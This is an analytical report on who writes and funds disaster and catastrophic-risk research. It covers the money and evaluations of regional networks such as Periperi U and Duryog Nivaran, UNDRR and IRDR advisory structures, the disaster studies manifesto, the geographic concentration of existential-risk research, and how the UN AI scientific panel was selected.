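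Duryog Nivaran's accounts show how far a single project can change a network. The figures are in millions of Sri Lankan rupees:

| Year to March | Income from donors | Total spending |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 0.9 | 1.5 |
| 2025 | 57.6 | 48.8 |
| 2026 | 87.9 | 88.2 |

Duryog Nivaran received donor income worth about $3,000 in the first year. It then joined a project on disaster governance funded by the Swedish government's aid agency and led by the International Rescue Committee, a large American charity. The network did most of its work the following year through this project, according to *Annual Report 2025/2026* (Senanayake, Herath and colleagues, 2026). It now has eight staff.

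It has used part of the money to support seven small projects by organisations in the region. The All India Disaster Mitigation Institute, a founding member, surveyed 150 small-business owners in five Indian urban areas about extreme heat. It reported that 95 per cent had lost income because of climate events and 53 per cent had suffered heat-related illness. IPCC authors studying Indian cities could use such research only if the institute publishes enough about its methods for them to judge how far the results apply to other businesses.

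Most of the roughly 25 organisations on the current membership list are charities and community groups, not universities. A member in Pakistan used its grant to strengthen twelve women-led unions so that they could deal directly with the disaster authorities, and trained more than 300 people. This work may do more for flood safety in Sindh than another journal article would, but it is unlikely to produce many authors for a global assessment.

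Duryog Nivaran has survived for thirty years, but its size has varied widely. In March 2026 its accumulated funds would have covered less than three months of spending at that year's rate, or about thirteen years at the 2023/24 rate. If the Swedish funding stopped, the network could probably continue as a volunteer committee with a small secretariat, but it would have to give up most of its staff and grants. Its members have formed a group to look for other funding, though Senanayake and colleagues describe grants as increasingly hard to get.

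### Periperi U and its evaluation

Periperi U (Partners Enhancing Resilience for People Exposed to Risks) tried to establish disaster research inside African universities, which can award degrees and keep employing people after a project ends. It began in 2006 with four universities, or five according to PreventionWeb's *PERIPERI U*, and grew to twelve in twelve countries, from Algeria to Madagascar. Ailsa Holloway, who ran a disaster-research unit in South Africa, coordinated it, and Stellenbosch University hosted the secretariat. The disaster office of the US Agency for International Development (USAID) funded it from the start.

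USAID's contract required an evaluation of the project's third phase, from July 2011 to July 2015. Ofir and Mentz (2015), in *Periperi U Phase III Summative Evaluation*, reached more than 200 people through interviews and surveys, with the help of a consultant in each of the eleven countries then taking part. They found that Periperi U had:

- helped to set up 12 degree programmes and 13 modules within other degrees
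- enrolled 593 students in these programmes during the phase, just over half of them postgraduates
- run 58 short courses for 1,447 people, many of them working in government or aid organisations
- produced 88 publications, up from 30 in the previous phase.

The growth in publications should be interpreted cautiously, because part of it came from two universities with strong public-health research. One of them had joined only during the phase, and not all of their papers were mainly about disaster risk. The journals were reasonably good, but other researchers seldom cited the articles. The USAID grant did not pay for postgraduate students or postdoctoral researchers, who do much of the research in most universities.

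Ofir and Mentz thought highly of the project and recommended that it continue. Officials gave them many examples of how a course had changed their thinking or their work. But the evaluators found only a few limited cases in which Periperi U's research had informed policy or practice, and said that measuring its impact would take a much more intensive study.

The partners also worked together less than they had intended. Universities in French- and Portuguese-speaking countries were at a disadvantage in joint work, so a network run by Africans still had some of the language problems that IPCC authors describe. Money had to pass from USAID through Stellenbosch to each partner, and in 2014 late payments also held up travel and planning.

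The evaluators named dependence on a single funder as one of the most serious threats to the project. Most partner universities provided offices, administration and staff time, but at least six depended on outside grants to pay some of their staff. Few partners had raised money elsewhere.

### After the American money

USAID renewed its support after the evaluation. Periperi U's *ICoE REaL* (2016) reports a $4.07 million agreement for 2016 to 2019, or just over $110,000 a year for each of the twelve universities. By mid-2019 the network was larger than ever. Periperi U's *Quarterly Report for the Second Quarter of 2018-2019 Reporting Period* (2019) lists 220 contributing staff and 1,231 students, more than a third of them at Ahmadu Bello University in Nigeria.

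According to the same report, the final USAID close-out was due by the end of November 2019. Periperi U's main grant had therefore ended more than five years before the Trump administration dismantled USAID in 2025. The 2025 freeze did threaten other partnerships between African and American universities, according to the University of Cape Town's *US aid freeze threatens higher education alliances in Africa* (2025).

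Some partners were short of money even before the close-out. Moi University in Kenya dropped a short course for local chiefs for lack of money, and the University of Buea in Cameroon was considering delaying its next master's class. Recruitment was also a problem in Mozambique, where a degree attracted one new student instead of the expected 70 because the university had started courses in oil and gas engineering.

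Other funders replaced part of the grant. Partners in Tanzania, Ethiopia, Uganda and Madagascar were already testing a method of assessing vulnerability for the World Food Programme. Gabier (2021) reports in *PERIPERIi U teaches and talks about disaster risk reduction* that the network worked with the World Bank on a four-week online course for 45 people from southern Africa in February 2021, followed by a series of online talks in April. One week of the course covered disaster risk financing, on which the network had worked with the World Bank before. Contract work like this keeps researchers employed, but the client usually chooses the research question.

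Public traces of joint work after 2021 are scarce. This fits what Ofir and Mentz expected, that some activities at individual universities would outlast the project but the partners' work as a group would not. The degrees had the best chance of lasting because universities had approved them and students paid fees for some of them. The twelve universities' current course lists would show how many remain.

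When a donor funds a network's secretariat, it is hard to find anyone else to take over the funding, because each university has reason to pay its own lecturers but little reason to pay someone in another country to arrange exchange visits. LA RED avoided this problem by having little central structure, though it also never offered degrees like Periperi U's.

### What would have happened without them

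Nobody knows how much of this would have happened without LA RED. Latin American social scientists were studying disasters before it existed, and researchers elsewhere were making similar arguments about vulnerability. They would probably have gone on publishing, and the UN might have become interested in small disasters by another route. It is less likely that several countries would have recorded their losses in the same way, because that required people to agree on a method and keep using it.

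Periperi U's effect is harder to separate from the quality of its members. Universities joined because they had someone who cared about the subject and managers willing to help, and such universities might have started a degree without American money. Comparing them with African universities that never joined would make the network look more effective than it was.

The universities joined at different times between 2006 and the late 2010s, which allows a better comparison. A researcher could count disaster-related courses, graduates and publications at each university for several years before and after it joined, and compare them with those at universities that joined later. If output rose soon after each one joined, whatever the year, the network would be the most likely explanation. The count should exclude papers on other subjects, because otherwise the arrival of a large public-health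 department would be mistaken for growth in disaster research.

LA RED, Duryog Nivaran and Periperi U are also well known partly because they lasted. A network that lost its grant after two years would have left few reports and perhaps no website. We therefore can't estimate from these three what share of such networks survive, and a funder starting a new one should expect worse odds than their histories suggest.

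## International disaster-risk bodies and the authorship of disaster research

Scientists from developing countries can also influence disaster policy from inside the UN. The UN Office for Disaster Risk Reduction (UNDRR) has its own scientific advisers, co-sponsors an international research programme and publishes a regular global assessment. Governments have much less control over who takes part in this work than they do in the IPCC, and officials at UNDRR and its partner organisations have much more.

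### The advisory groups

UNDRR, then called UNISDR, formed a global science and technology advisory group in 2012 to replace an earlier committee. Under rules set out in UNISDR (2018), the group had up to 21 unpaid members with two-year terms. The office put out an open call for candidates, and the group's chairs, the head of the office and its staff chose the members, aiming for "an appropriate geographical, gender and age balance".

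UNDRR also has regional advisory groups for Africa, the Americas, the Arab states, Asia-Pacific and Europe. Under the 2018 rules, each was expected to nominate two or three people for the global group, so regional nominees could have held between 10 and 15 of the 21 seats. A scientist whose ministry ignored the call for nominations could still join, because other scientists in the region or the candidates themselves submitted the names.

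However, the advisers were less independent than IPCC authors. They needed approval from both the chair and the office they advised to publish anything in the group's name. They also had to help raise money for their own working groups, which is presumably easier for someone at a rich university.

Leaders of regional networks did become members. According to IRDR (2017), the 21 people appointed that July included Ailsa Holloway of Periperi U. The regional groups may since have replaced the global one. They are the only groups listed in *Partnerships & Stakeholders*, UNDRR's overview of its work with scientists.

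UNISDR's Asia-Pacific office formed the regional group for Asia in May 2015, whereas the African Union itself created the one for Africa in 2019. The African Union has advertised openly for board members, as African Forest Forum's *Call for Expression of Interest for Board Members of AfSTAG and AYAB* shows. The African group did not hold its first symposium until 2025, in Victoria Falls, Zimbabwe, according to fundsforNGOs' *AU Launches Inaugural Science and Technology Symposium to Strengthen Disaster Resilience* (2025). Periperi U helped to organise the symposium, which is one of the few public signs of joint work by that network since 2021.

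### A research programme based in Beijing

Integrated Research on Disaster Risk (IRDR) is an international programme that UNDRR runs jointly with the International Science Council, a worldwide association of science academies and scientific unions. Its first phase lasted from 2010 to 2020, and a second ten-year phase began in May 2023. The Chinese Academy of Sciences hosts the programme's office.

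A Scientific Committee of up to 15 people guides the programme. According to IRDR's *Terms of Reference of the Scientific Committee* (2023), eight seats are for individual experts and seven are for people from its national committees, research centres and young scientists' programme. The International Science Council appoints the members after consulting UNDRR and IRDR's director, and tries to balance regions "to the extent possible". The two vice-chairs announced with the latest committee, Christopher Garimoi Orach and Naxhelli Ruiz-Rivera, work in Uganda and Mexico.

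IRDR also recognises existing institutes as international centres of excellence. The title doesn't come with a budget, and IRDR's 2026 call required applicants to identify their own funding, which favours institutes that already have money. In July, IRDR (2026) announced six new centres from Africa, Asia, Europe and North America, but none from Latin America.

The young scientists' programme offers mentoring and contacts. Its latest call attracted 19 qualified candidates for 10 places, according to IRDR's *Newsletter Issue 5* (2026). The IPCC's chapter scientist posts drew far more interest, probably because they come with a stipend.

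National committees are supposed to link IRDR to each country's researchers, but they can become inactive. Indonesia's did after the government merged the country's research bodies, and in April 2026 IRDR signed a letter of intent to revive it. After surveying its national committees, IRDR's Scientific Committee agreed that the programme needed to revitalise its links with them.

Hughes and colleagues found that the country hosting an IPCC support unit tends to dominate the report. Something similar may be happening at IRDR, even though its host, China, is usually classed as a developing country. All three summer schools that IRDR supported in 2026, and the launch of its youth innovation scheme, took place in Beijing or Shanghai. This is weak evidence, since nearby events are the easiest for any office to support, and at least one of the schools covered all costs for students from abroad.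 Still, a student in another developing country, such as Malawi, may find Beijing no easier to reach than Geneva.

### The Global Assessment Report

UNDRR has a separate advisory board for its main publication, the *Global Assessment Report on Disaster Risk Reduction*. The process for choosing people and approving text differs from the IPCC's at every stage:

| | Who proposes people | Who chooses them | Who approves the text |
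|---|---|---|---|
| IPCC reports | Mostly national focal points | The Working Group's Bureau | Governments, line by line for the summary |
| UNDRR's global advisory group (2018 rules) | Regional groups and the candidates themselves | The group's chairs and UNDRR | The group's chair and UNDRR |
| *Global Assessment Report* | UNDRR | UNDRR | UNDRR, without line-by-line approval by governments |

UNDRR can therefore appoint a good author from Chad without waiting for Chad's government to nominate one. It can also publish on time, and oil-exporting countries cannot remove figures from its reports. But outsiders have trouble checking how widely it searched for authors. The IPCC publishes the regional shares of both its nominees and its authors, whereas an office that invites authors directly has no list of nominees to compare them with.

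This arrangement gives UNDRR's own staff a lot of influence. Andrew Maskrey of LA RED, for example, had more say over the report as its coordinator than he could have had as one adviser among 21. Counting advisers or contributors by region would miss this influence.

### Where researchers write and where disasters kill

In *A Global Outlook on Disaster Science* (2017), the publisher Elsevier compared countries' disaster research with their disaster losses. It found that the countries with the most deaths tended to be poor and to publish little on the subject, while countries with large economic losses tended to publish a lot. This is roughly as expected, because rich countries have more universities, more expensive buildings and better protection for the people inside them.

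Elsevier's data stop in 2016, and an updated count would have to allow for disaster deaths varying enormously from year to year. The 2010 earthquake in Haiti killed so many people that Haiti's share of the world's disaster deaths depends mostly on whether the chosen period includes it. A period of twenty or thirty years would be fairer but would still miss many of the rarest disasters.

The large citation databases favour journals in English, so they would leave out much of what LA RED published in Spanish. Publication counts by country also usually record where the authors work, not which place they studied. If a team from California interviews flood survivors in Mozambique and publishes without a Mozambican co-author, the paper adds to American output. It would be more useful to count how many of the papers about disasters in Mozambique had a first author working there.

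The figures on deaths may also become harder to get. Most global comparisons rely on EM-DAT, which lost its core funding from USAID in February 2025. IRDR warns that the database could close and has asked its members to sign an open letter supporting it. DesInventar could fill part of the gap, but only for countries that keep their local records up to date.

### The disaster studies manifesto

In 2019, JC Gaillard, a geographer at the University of Auckland, and 24 other main signatories launched a manifesto, *Power, Prestige & Forgotten Values*, which is now on the Radix website in twelve languages. They argue that outside experts routinely lead research on other people's disasters and take the credit for it. These experts often "discover" what residents already knew, publish it in English in prestigious journals, and never tell the people they studied what they found. They say funders encourage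 this by paying for fashionable topics and for projects that suit donors' foreign policy.

The signatories want local researchers to lead any project on disasters where they live, from the proposal to the published paper. They think outsiders should come only when needed and leave the decisions to local people, and that residents should lead the work where there are no local researchers. They also promise to cite local publications, create openings for work in other languages, and invite researchers from the places they study to help lead projects in the signatories' own countries. For example, a Filipino scientist might study how Auckland prepares for a volcanic eruption.

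By 2022, 575 scholars from 63 countries had endorsed the manifesto, according to *Guest editorial* (Yadav, Lassa and colleagues, 2022), which introduces a disaster journal's special issue responding to it. But only nine of the 25 main signatories (36 per cent) worked in the Global South, by the definition Carbon Brief uses for IPCC authors. That is slightly less than the South's share of authors in the IPCC's sixth assessment. The signatories acknowledge that they have not always met the manifesto's standards themselves.

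Gaillard has since taken the argument further, pointing out in *Imagining the future of disaster studies* that most researchers in the field call disasters a social construct, yet apply words with Latin roots, such as "vulnerability" and "resilience", to every society in the world. *The epistemological non-sense of disaster studies and some more sensible prospects* extends this to gender, arguing that Western categories of men and women do not fit everywhere and that researchers should treat disasters as equally specific to their context.

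This is a good reason to ask people in a flooded town what they think happened to them, but the general concepts can still be useful. LA RED's researchers, who worked in Spanish and from Latin American cases, found vulnerability useful for explaining why some people's houses fell down and others' did not. Officials also need some common categories to compare losses between countries or decide where aid should go.

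Deciding who is local is harder than the manifesto suggests. A geographer from Kathmandu may be almost as much of a stranger in a Himalayan village as one from Auckland, and may belong to a caste or class that the villagers have reason to distrust. *Disaster conversations* (2021), written in response to the manifesto, discusses this difficulty through an exchange among researchers who are insiders in some respects and outsiders in others. Outsiders can also have advantages. A foreigner can report that officials ignored the building code and then go home, while a researcher paid by the government may hesitate to write it.

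The manifesto's supporters have partly met this objection. In a later document, the Disaster Studies Accord, they replaced general principles with questions for researchers to ask before and during a study, such as who decided that the research was needed, who will analyse the data and who will own it. They explain that no rigid list of rules could suit every society. Researchers can apply the questions more easily than the principles, though they can also more easily answer them in their own favour. A journal could make the questions more demanding by publishing the answers alongside each paper.

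Money is probably the greatest obstacle. The signatories want local funders to pay for most research, with foreign money only supplementing it. Yet even Periperi U and Duryog Nivaran have depended heavily on foreign donors. Unless governments in poor countries spend much more on research, foreign donors will continue to pay for most of it. Those donors will then decide whether local researchers can choose the topics and hold the budgets.

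### The 2023 note on global catastrophes

Nuclear winter has no local experts in the manifesto's sense, because nobody has lived through one and it would affect every country. UNDRR and the International Science Council addressed such risks in *Hazards with Escalation Potential*, a briefing note by Stauffer, Kirsch-Wood and colleagues (2023). The note examines which hazards could grow into an existential catastrophe or a global one, meaning one that kills at least a tenth of humanity or has a lasting effect on its course.

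The two organisations already had a list of 302 hazards, from flash floods to computer failures. Stauffer and colleagues sent a survey to expert groups linked to UNDRR, asking which of these could escalate that far, and used 254 responses. They ranked each hazard by the share of respondents who said that it could:

agreement = yes answers ÷ (yes answers + no answers)

All 26 people who gave an opinion on international armed conflict said it could escalate, for a score of 100 per cent. For flash floods, 38 said yes and 39 said no, for a score of 49 per cent. War therefore ranked much higher, even though more people thought flash floods could escalate. The method is reasonable, but a hazard can rank high on very few answers because the cut-off was only five responses.

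The ten hazards with the highest agreement included pandemics, nuclear weapons, volcanic gases, resistance to antibiotics and similar drugs, and attacks on internet-connected devices. None was a flood, storm or drought. Respondents also named climate change and artificial intelligence, which were not on the list of 302 hazards. The note treats both as forces that make other hazards worse.

Stauffer and colleagues recommend studying how past disasters such as the West African Ebola outbreak spread, and looking for "circuit-breaker" actions that could stop a crisis from growing. They think central government should take charge of these risks because emergency agencies already have enough to do. They also think countries with weak risk management need help to improve it.

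Stauffer and colleagues also want governments to focus on the hazards most likely to escalate, and not just on the most likely and frequent ones. This is almost the opposite of LA RED's case for paying more attention to small, frequent disasters. They argue that preparing for realistic worst cases makes societies more resilient to every kind of disaster. This is true of food reserves and hospitals, but much less so of controls on dangerous virus research. A finance minister in Honduras who had money for only drains or pandemic planning would still have to choose between them.

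All seven authors worked in Switzerland, France or Britain. Two were at the Simon Institute for Longterm Governance in Geneva, which paid for the survey and literature review. Two were at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, and the others worked for UNDRR, the International Science Council and University College London.

The two Cambridge authors also wrote the background review that UNDRR and the International Science Council commissioned for the note, and published it two years later as *Existential Risk and Global Catastrophic Risk* (Sundaram and Mani, 2025). They searched Scopus for English-language work that used the term "existential risk" or "global catastrophic risk", and found that authors in the United States and Britain had contributed to 64.8 per cent of it and authors elsewhere in Europe to 38.8 per cent. South America's share was 3.4 per cent, southern and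 south-eastern Asia's 3.6 per cent and Africa's 1.1 per cent. The shares add up to more than 100 per cent, presumably because papers with authors in several regions count more than once.

Sundaram and Mani call this a crude analysis, and it probably understates the South's contribution, because an epidemiologist in Lagos who works on the next pandemic may never write the words "existential risk". Sundaram and Mani also write that no institution in Asia or Africa focuses explicitly on these risks, although their appendix lists centres at Kyoto University and Peking University as mainly dedicated to them. Still, the briefing note's literature review used the same kind of search, so most of its sources came from the same few countries as its authors.

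Scientists from the South did have some part in the note. Its three reviewers included Omar Darío Cardona of LA RED and Shuaib Lwasa, a Ugandan researcher on cities. Stauffer and colleagues also held two online consultations and thanked 21 more people for comments, several of them from Africa, the Caribbean and Asia.

The note's acknowledgements don't mention UNDRR's regional advisory groups by name. Members may have answered the survey or commented as individuals, and comparing the acknowledgements with the groups' membership lists would show how many did. But reviewers comment on a draft after others have chosen the question, the sources and the method. UNDRR could have asked each of its five regional groups to nominate an author, much as its 2018 rules did for the global group. With Cardona or somebody like him on the writing team, the note might at least have discussed what a poor country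 should give up to prepare for a catastrophe.

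## Where existential-risk research is done and attempts to widen it

Most authors and sources for the UNDRR note on global catastrophes came from a few rich countries, and the same is true of the field as a whole. *The state of global catastrophic risk research* (Jehn, Engler and colleagues, 2025) reports that authors in the United States and Britain contribute about 60 per cent of the field's publications. By comparison, about 17 per cent of authors and editors for the IPCC's seventh assessment work in those two countries.

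### Counting the field

In July 2024, Jehn and colleagues searched OpenAlex, an open catalogue of scholarly work, for documents containing "existential risk" or "global catastrophic risk". They found 3,437, though some were about unrelated subjects, such as the risk an illness poses to a patient.

They sorted the documents by comparing reference lists, since two papers that cite the same works are probably about similar topics. A shared reference counted for less the more documents cited it. For example, if 200 documents cite the 2002 paper in which the philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term "existential risk", that citation adds only 1/200 to the strength of the link between any two of them. A reference that only two documents share adds 1/2.

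Jehn and colleagues dropped documents with few or no links to the rest, along with clusters on other subjects, which left 1,105 documents in ten clusters. The clusters on AI and climate change are the largest, and others cover topics such as pandemics, governance and how to feed people after a catastrophe.

Authors in Germany, Australia and Canada also contribute a good deal, and the vast majority of authors are from OECD countries. The OECD is mostly rich countries, but it includes Mexico, Chile, Colombia and Costa Rica, so its share of authors is not quite the same as the North's. Sundaram and Mani found a similar American and British share, but this is only weak confirmation because both teams searched for the same two English terms and Lalitha Sundaram belonged to both.

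Anyone who studies these dangers without using either term is missing from both counts. Jehn and colleagues acknowledge that the relevant literature is much larger than the set they found. Nuclear war doesn't have its own cluster, although researchers have studied it for about as long as they have studied climate change. A Spanish report on *riesgos catastróficos globales* would not match the search unless it also used the English term.

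Sorting by references could exclude more Southern work, because a paper that cites mostly local sources will have few links to the rest of the field. Jehn and colleagues reduced this problem by checking the unconnected documents by hand and restoring a few. Their figure of 60 per cent is a reasonable estimate of who publishes work described as existential-risk research, but it is a poor guide to who knows about famine or epidemics.

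A few people write most of the papers in the clusters on the field's foundations and on food security, but not in the other clusters. Seth Baum and David Denkenberger have published the most overall, and none of the ten most prolific authors is a woman. Many of the ten were at four organisations: the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters, the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which has since closed. Jehn and colleagues think this concentration makes it hard for researchers outside the United States and Britain to start working on the subject.

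### Whose values define a catastrophe

In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2024) argue that the field's narrow base affects its conclusions. Both worked in the field when they posted the first version (Cremer and Kemp 2021), Carla Zoe Cremer at the Future of Humanity Institute and Luke Kemp at the Cambridge centre. Kemp later worked on Jehn's review.

Cremer and Kemp start from the usual definitions of existential risk, which include the loss of humanity's future potential as well as extinction, so somebody has to decide what that potential is. Under Bostrom's definition, a billion years of sustainable and fair living without major technological progress would be an existential catastrophe. Cremer and Kemp think few people would agree. They trace the definition to a combination of beliefs that is rare worldwide: that technology should transform human beings, that a larger total of happiness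 is always better, and that the far future matters most.

Most existential-risk researchers work in Oxford, Cambridge or the San Francisco Bay Area, and much of their funding comes from billionaires and millionaires. Cremer and Kemp conclude that a small, unrepresentative group is choosing which risks everyone else should take. They want the field to include researchers from more backgrounds and nationalities, and citizens' assemblies to consider policies before governments adopt them.

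Cremer and Kemp also argue that diversity would make the research more accurate, citing a result by Lu Hong and Scott Page that a diverse group can solve a problem better than a group of individually stronger but similar people. But that result assumes that every member is competent enough to make progress on the problem. It also concerns diversity in ways of thinking, and Corbera and colleagues' study of IPCC authors suggested that adding nationalities may do little to increase that. Cremer and Kemp cite surveys of philosophers, transhumanists and the public, but none that compares existential-risk researchers in different countries. Moving some of the research to Nairobi might therefore change the values behind it less than they hope.

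In May 2023, the Oxford and Cambridge institutes held a workshop on these disagreements, and 18 participants signed Futerman, Beard and colleagues' *Statement on Pluralism in Existential Risk Studies* (2023). The signatories, who included Jehn, called it "vitally important" to create opportunities for people outside the United States and Northern Europe, and said newcomers should not have to join on terms set by those already in charge. They also wanted more people to make decisions about funding. Only one signatory, Mónica Ulloa Ruiz, listed an organisation that works mainly on Spanish-speaking countries.

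### Defences of a concentrated field

The signatories admitted that pluralism would take time and money, cause more conflict, and make it harder for the field to agree quickly on priorities. These drawbacks are a good part of the case for concentration. If a catastrophe could happen soon, a small group that agrees on what to do may achieve more than a large one that is still debating definitions. Being near the people one wants to influence also helps, and several of the leading AI companies are in the Bay Area.

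Gideon Futerman, the statement's main author, posted it on a forum for effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good and has funded much of this research. Several commenters objected. John Halstead, who has written about climate risk, argued that the signatories praised diversity in general but did not want every kind of it. His example was homophobia, a popular view in many non-Western countries, which Futerman agreed had no place in the field. Another commenter asked which neglected ideas deserved a second look and which did not.

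Halstead also opposed weighing nationality or other demographic characteristics in hiring, because he thought the people who do best on work-related criteria would do the job best. He added that effective altruism is a tiny part of the world's efforts to do good, so making it more like the rest would reduce the variety of approaches overall.

Futerman replied that the statement was about existential-risk research as a whole, not effective altruism. He suggested mentoring, outreach in developing countries, funding in more places and better advertising of jobs. Halstead's point about hiring doesn't count against these measures, which increase the number of candidates without changing how anyone chooses among them. His point about vagueness is stronger, because the statement doesn't specify how many researchers from which regions would be enough, or what they should be free to change.

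These commenters defended a way of thinking and a way of hiring, both of which an institute in Bogotá could have. None of them defended Oxford or California as locations.

### Riesgos Catastróficos Globales

Riesgos Catastróficos Globales (RCG) set out to improve how Spanish-speaking countries manage global catastrophic risks. After a pilot programme in Spain, it sought another $733,000 for 2023. By March it had a new team but limited money. It decided to focus on food security during a nuclear winter and to expand into pandemics and AI if donors gave more (Sevilla, García and colleagues, *Introducing the new Riesgos Catastróficos Globales team*, 2023).

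The new team, Riesgos Catastróficos Globales, published two large reports and ten articles within months. Argentina invited it to write a section on sudden losses of sunlight, such as those after a nuclear war or huge volcanic eruption, for the country's 2024–2030 risk management plan. But the team reported that its main fundraising had failed and that it would have to pause at the end of September. It asked for $87,000 to cover the next six months, and donors gave $95,000.

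RCG later became the Observatorio de Riesgos Catastróficos Globales (ORCG). In 2024 it surveyed biosafety professionals in nine countries and published a study of Argentina in a nuclear winter. According to ORCG's *2024* (2024), the study found that Argentina could avoid famine and still export large amounts of food to its neighbours if it adapted its food system in time. The study illustrates what regional researchers can add. A global model might show only that harvests would fall, but Argentine officials need to know which foods the country could produce instead.

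ORCG had secure funding only for its work on AI. Longview Philanthropy funded its work on the European Union's AI Act, and Open Philanthropy funded a project tracking AI risks. In April 2025, ORCG warned that it might have to stop everything except AI governance, and asked for at least $55,000 within a month to keep the other work going. It is unclear whether it got the money. The request was small by the field's standards, since Cremer and Kemp had counted $196 million in Open Philanthropy grants for potential risks from AI by December 2021.

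Because donors put AI first, Riesgos Catastróficos Globales, an organisation set up to serve Spanish-speaking countries, had secure funding for work on European AI law but not for plans to feed Brazil after a nuclear war. The donors may have had good reasons. A commenter on a funding page for the organisation liked the team and its projects but asked how much the projects would reduce catastrophic risk, even if they were unusually successful.

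### Fellowships in Kenya and South Africa

The ILINA Program, based in Kenya, trains young African researchers. Its junior fellowship combines a seminar with a mentored research project on AI and other catastrophic risks. In its successful grant application, *ILINA Junior Research Fellowship*, ILINA requested enough to pay each fellow $12,000, in line with similar fellowships elsewhere, and to cover travel. The programme was still recruiting for its governance and technical tracks in February 2026.

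ILINA counts it as a success when its alumni join leading AI governance organisations. Many of these are in Britain or the United States, so the programme could produce more African researchers without moving much research to Africa. Its coordinator, Cecil Abungu, is a doctoral student at Cambridge. Kennedy Mbeva, a Kenyan who contributed to the IPCC's sixth assessment and served on Kenya's delegation to the UN climate talks, now studies catastrophic risk at Cambridge, according to CSaP's *Dr Kennedy Mbeva*. Counting research by institution would class both men's work as British.

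A fellowship at the University of Cape Town keeps its participants in Africa while they research cooperative AI, or how AI systems and people can work together without harmful conflict. Manifund's *Fund a Fellow for the Cooperative AI Research Fellowship* puts the cost at about $20,500 per fellow, nearly half of it for stipends. When the organisers appealed for funding, they had money for six fellows and room for up to nine more. Funding all 15 would have cost about $308,000.

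Whoever runs a fellowship also influences what its fellows study. In 2025, the ILINA Program suggested studying how to make governments in the Global South more concerned about existential risks from AI, which assumes that they should be. The first topic in its *ILINA 5.0. JRF Areas of Interest (Governance Track)* is African policymaking, including research based on new data about AI's effects in African countries, though the aim is still policy that serves AI safety. Research ICT Africa's *RIA Announces 2026 Africa Just AI Conference Fellows* (2026) describes a different approach, in which four researchers from southern African universities spend three months helping to develop a research framework centred on justice.

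### Disagreement over which AI risks matter

In *Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI*, Abungu, Iradukunda and colleagues (2024) make the fullest case that developing countries should worry about advanced AI. They expected that within five to ten years AI systems would be able to do economically valuable work at least as well as people. They argue that such systems could damage poorer economies, make wars more destructive, entrench authoritarian governments, manipulate people, weaken local cultures, and escape human control, possibly causing extinction.

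Their economic argument is the most specific. Many developing countries compete by offering cheap labour. If AI can do the same work for less, companies will bring that work back to rich countries, first from call centres and IT services and later, as robots improve, from factories. Developing countries would lose export income while the countries that own the AI collected most of the gains. Rich countries would lose jobs too, but their exports depend less on cheap labour.

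In *Existentially Adverse Outcomes from AI in the Global South*, Singh and Vale argue that harms in the present and near future deserve more concern than a hypothetical superintelligence. They point to autonomous weapons in Libya, chatbots replacing call-centre workers in the Philippines, and the mining AI requires and the electronic waste it produces. In their view, whether a risk is existential depends on both the hazard and how exposed and vulnerable people are, so a hazard that rich countries could survive may threaten a poorer population's existence.

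Both papers therefore include weapons and lost jobs. They differ mainly on whether to concentrate on systems already in use or on more powerful ones, and on whether studying more powerful systems takes money and attention from those in use. Singh and Vale go too far in calling present harms equal in magnitude to those that existential-risk researchers predict, because none of their examples comes close to killing everyone. But the harms they describe are already happening, while experts dispute how likely extinction is. Abungu and colleagues can reply that waiting for proof would leave no time to influence how companies build the technology.

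This disagreement doesn't follow a line between North and South. Singh and Vale were doctoral candidates at Edinburgh and Leiden. Only one of the five people who wrote the paper on highly capable AI was at a university in the South, and a Canadian think tank published it. According to PROSIC (2025), more than 30 Latin American specialists who met at the British embassy in Mexico City in September 2025 concluded that the region's risks did not lie in training AI models. A panel that appointed one African and one Latin American to speak for the South could get either view, depending on whom it chose.

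### What African researchers changed

*Assessing the Case for Africa-Centric AI Safety Evaluations* (Ireri, Abungu and colleagues, 2026) shows how new authors can change a research question while still studying catastrophic risk. Anthropic and OpenAI define catastrophic or severe harm as thousands of deaths (or, for OpenAI, grave injuries) or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Ireri and colleagues keep the threshold of thousands of deaths or grave injuries but replace the dollar figure with damage equal to 5 per cent of a country's GDP.

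For a country with a GDP of $20 billion, their threshold is $1 billion. Under the companies' definitions, an AI system could wipe out a year of that country's output without causing enough economic damage to qualify. Researchers in a large economy could easily overlook this, because damage on that scale would look small to them.

Ireri and colleagues also want safety tests to reflect unreliable infrastructure, weak government and armed conflict. A model that passes a test in California might still contribute to a disaster in a place where hospitals have no backup if the model fails. They propose ways to identify such dangers, but have not yet shown through testing that current evaluations miss them.

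They found much less that was specific to Africa about misalignment, in which AI systems pursue goals their developers did not intend. They expect African conditions to expose weaknesses that exist everywhere, because the models will be used in situations unlike those in their training and testing. If they are right, a laboratory in London could find some of the same weaknesses by imitating those conditions, but its researchers would need someone to tell them which conditions to imitate.

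## Geographic balance in international AI assessments

Governments can consult two international assessments of AI, which include people from developing countries in different ways. The UN set up the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in 2025. Its 40 members come from all the UN's regions and are jointly responsible for its reports. The International AI Safety Report, which grew out of a 2023 summit in Britain, is written by independent experts with advice from a separate panel of nominees, most of them from governments. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, chairs the Safety Report and co-chairs the UN panel.

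### How the UN chose its panel

Anyone could apply to join the UN panel between 25 September and 31 October 2025 by filling in a form and emailing a CV of at most three pages. Candidates did not need a nomination from a focal point or any other official, so a computer scientist in Accra could apply even if no one in her ministry knew about the panel. However, the UN's *Open Call for Candidates* asked for applications in English.

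The UN received more than 2,600 applications from over 140 countries for the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, or about 65 for each seat, according to the panel's *FAQ*. In *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members*, UN Secretary-General António Guterres said that the International Telecommunication Union, UNESCO and the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies had reviewed the candidates. He proposed 40 names to the General Assembly on 4 February 2026.

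Unlike the IPCC's figures, the *FAQ* doesn't break applications down by region, so if a region has few seats, outsiders can't tell whether few people there applied or the reviewers rejected most of those who did.

In the resolution that created the panel, the UN General Assembly (2025) told Guterres to choose members based on expertise, a mix of disciplines, and geographical and gender balance, taking into account candidates from developing countries. No more than two members may share a nationality or an affiliation. Governments could also nominate people, and Guterres had to give their nominations "due consideration" but was not bound by them.

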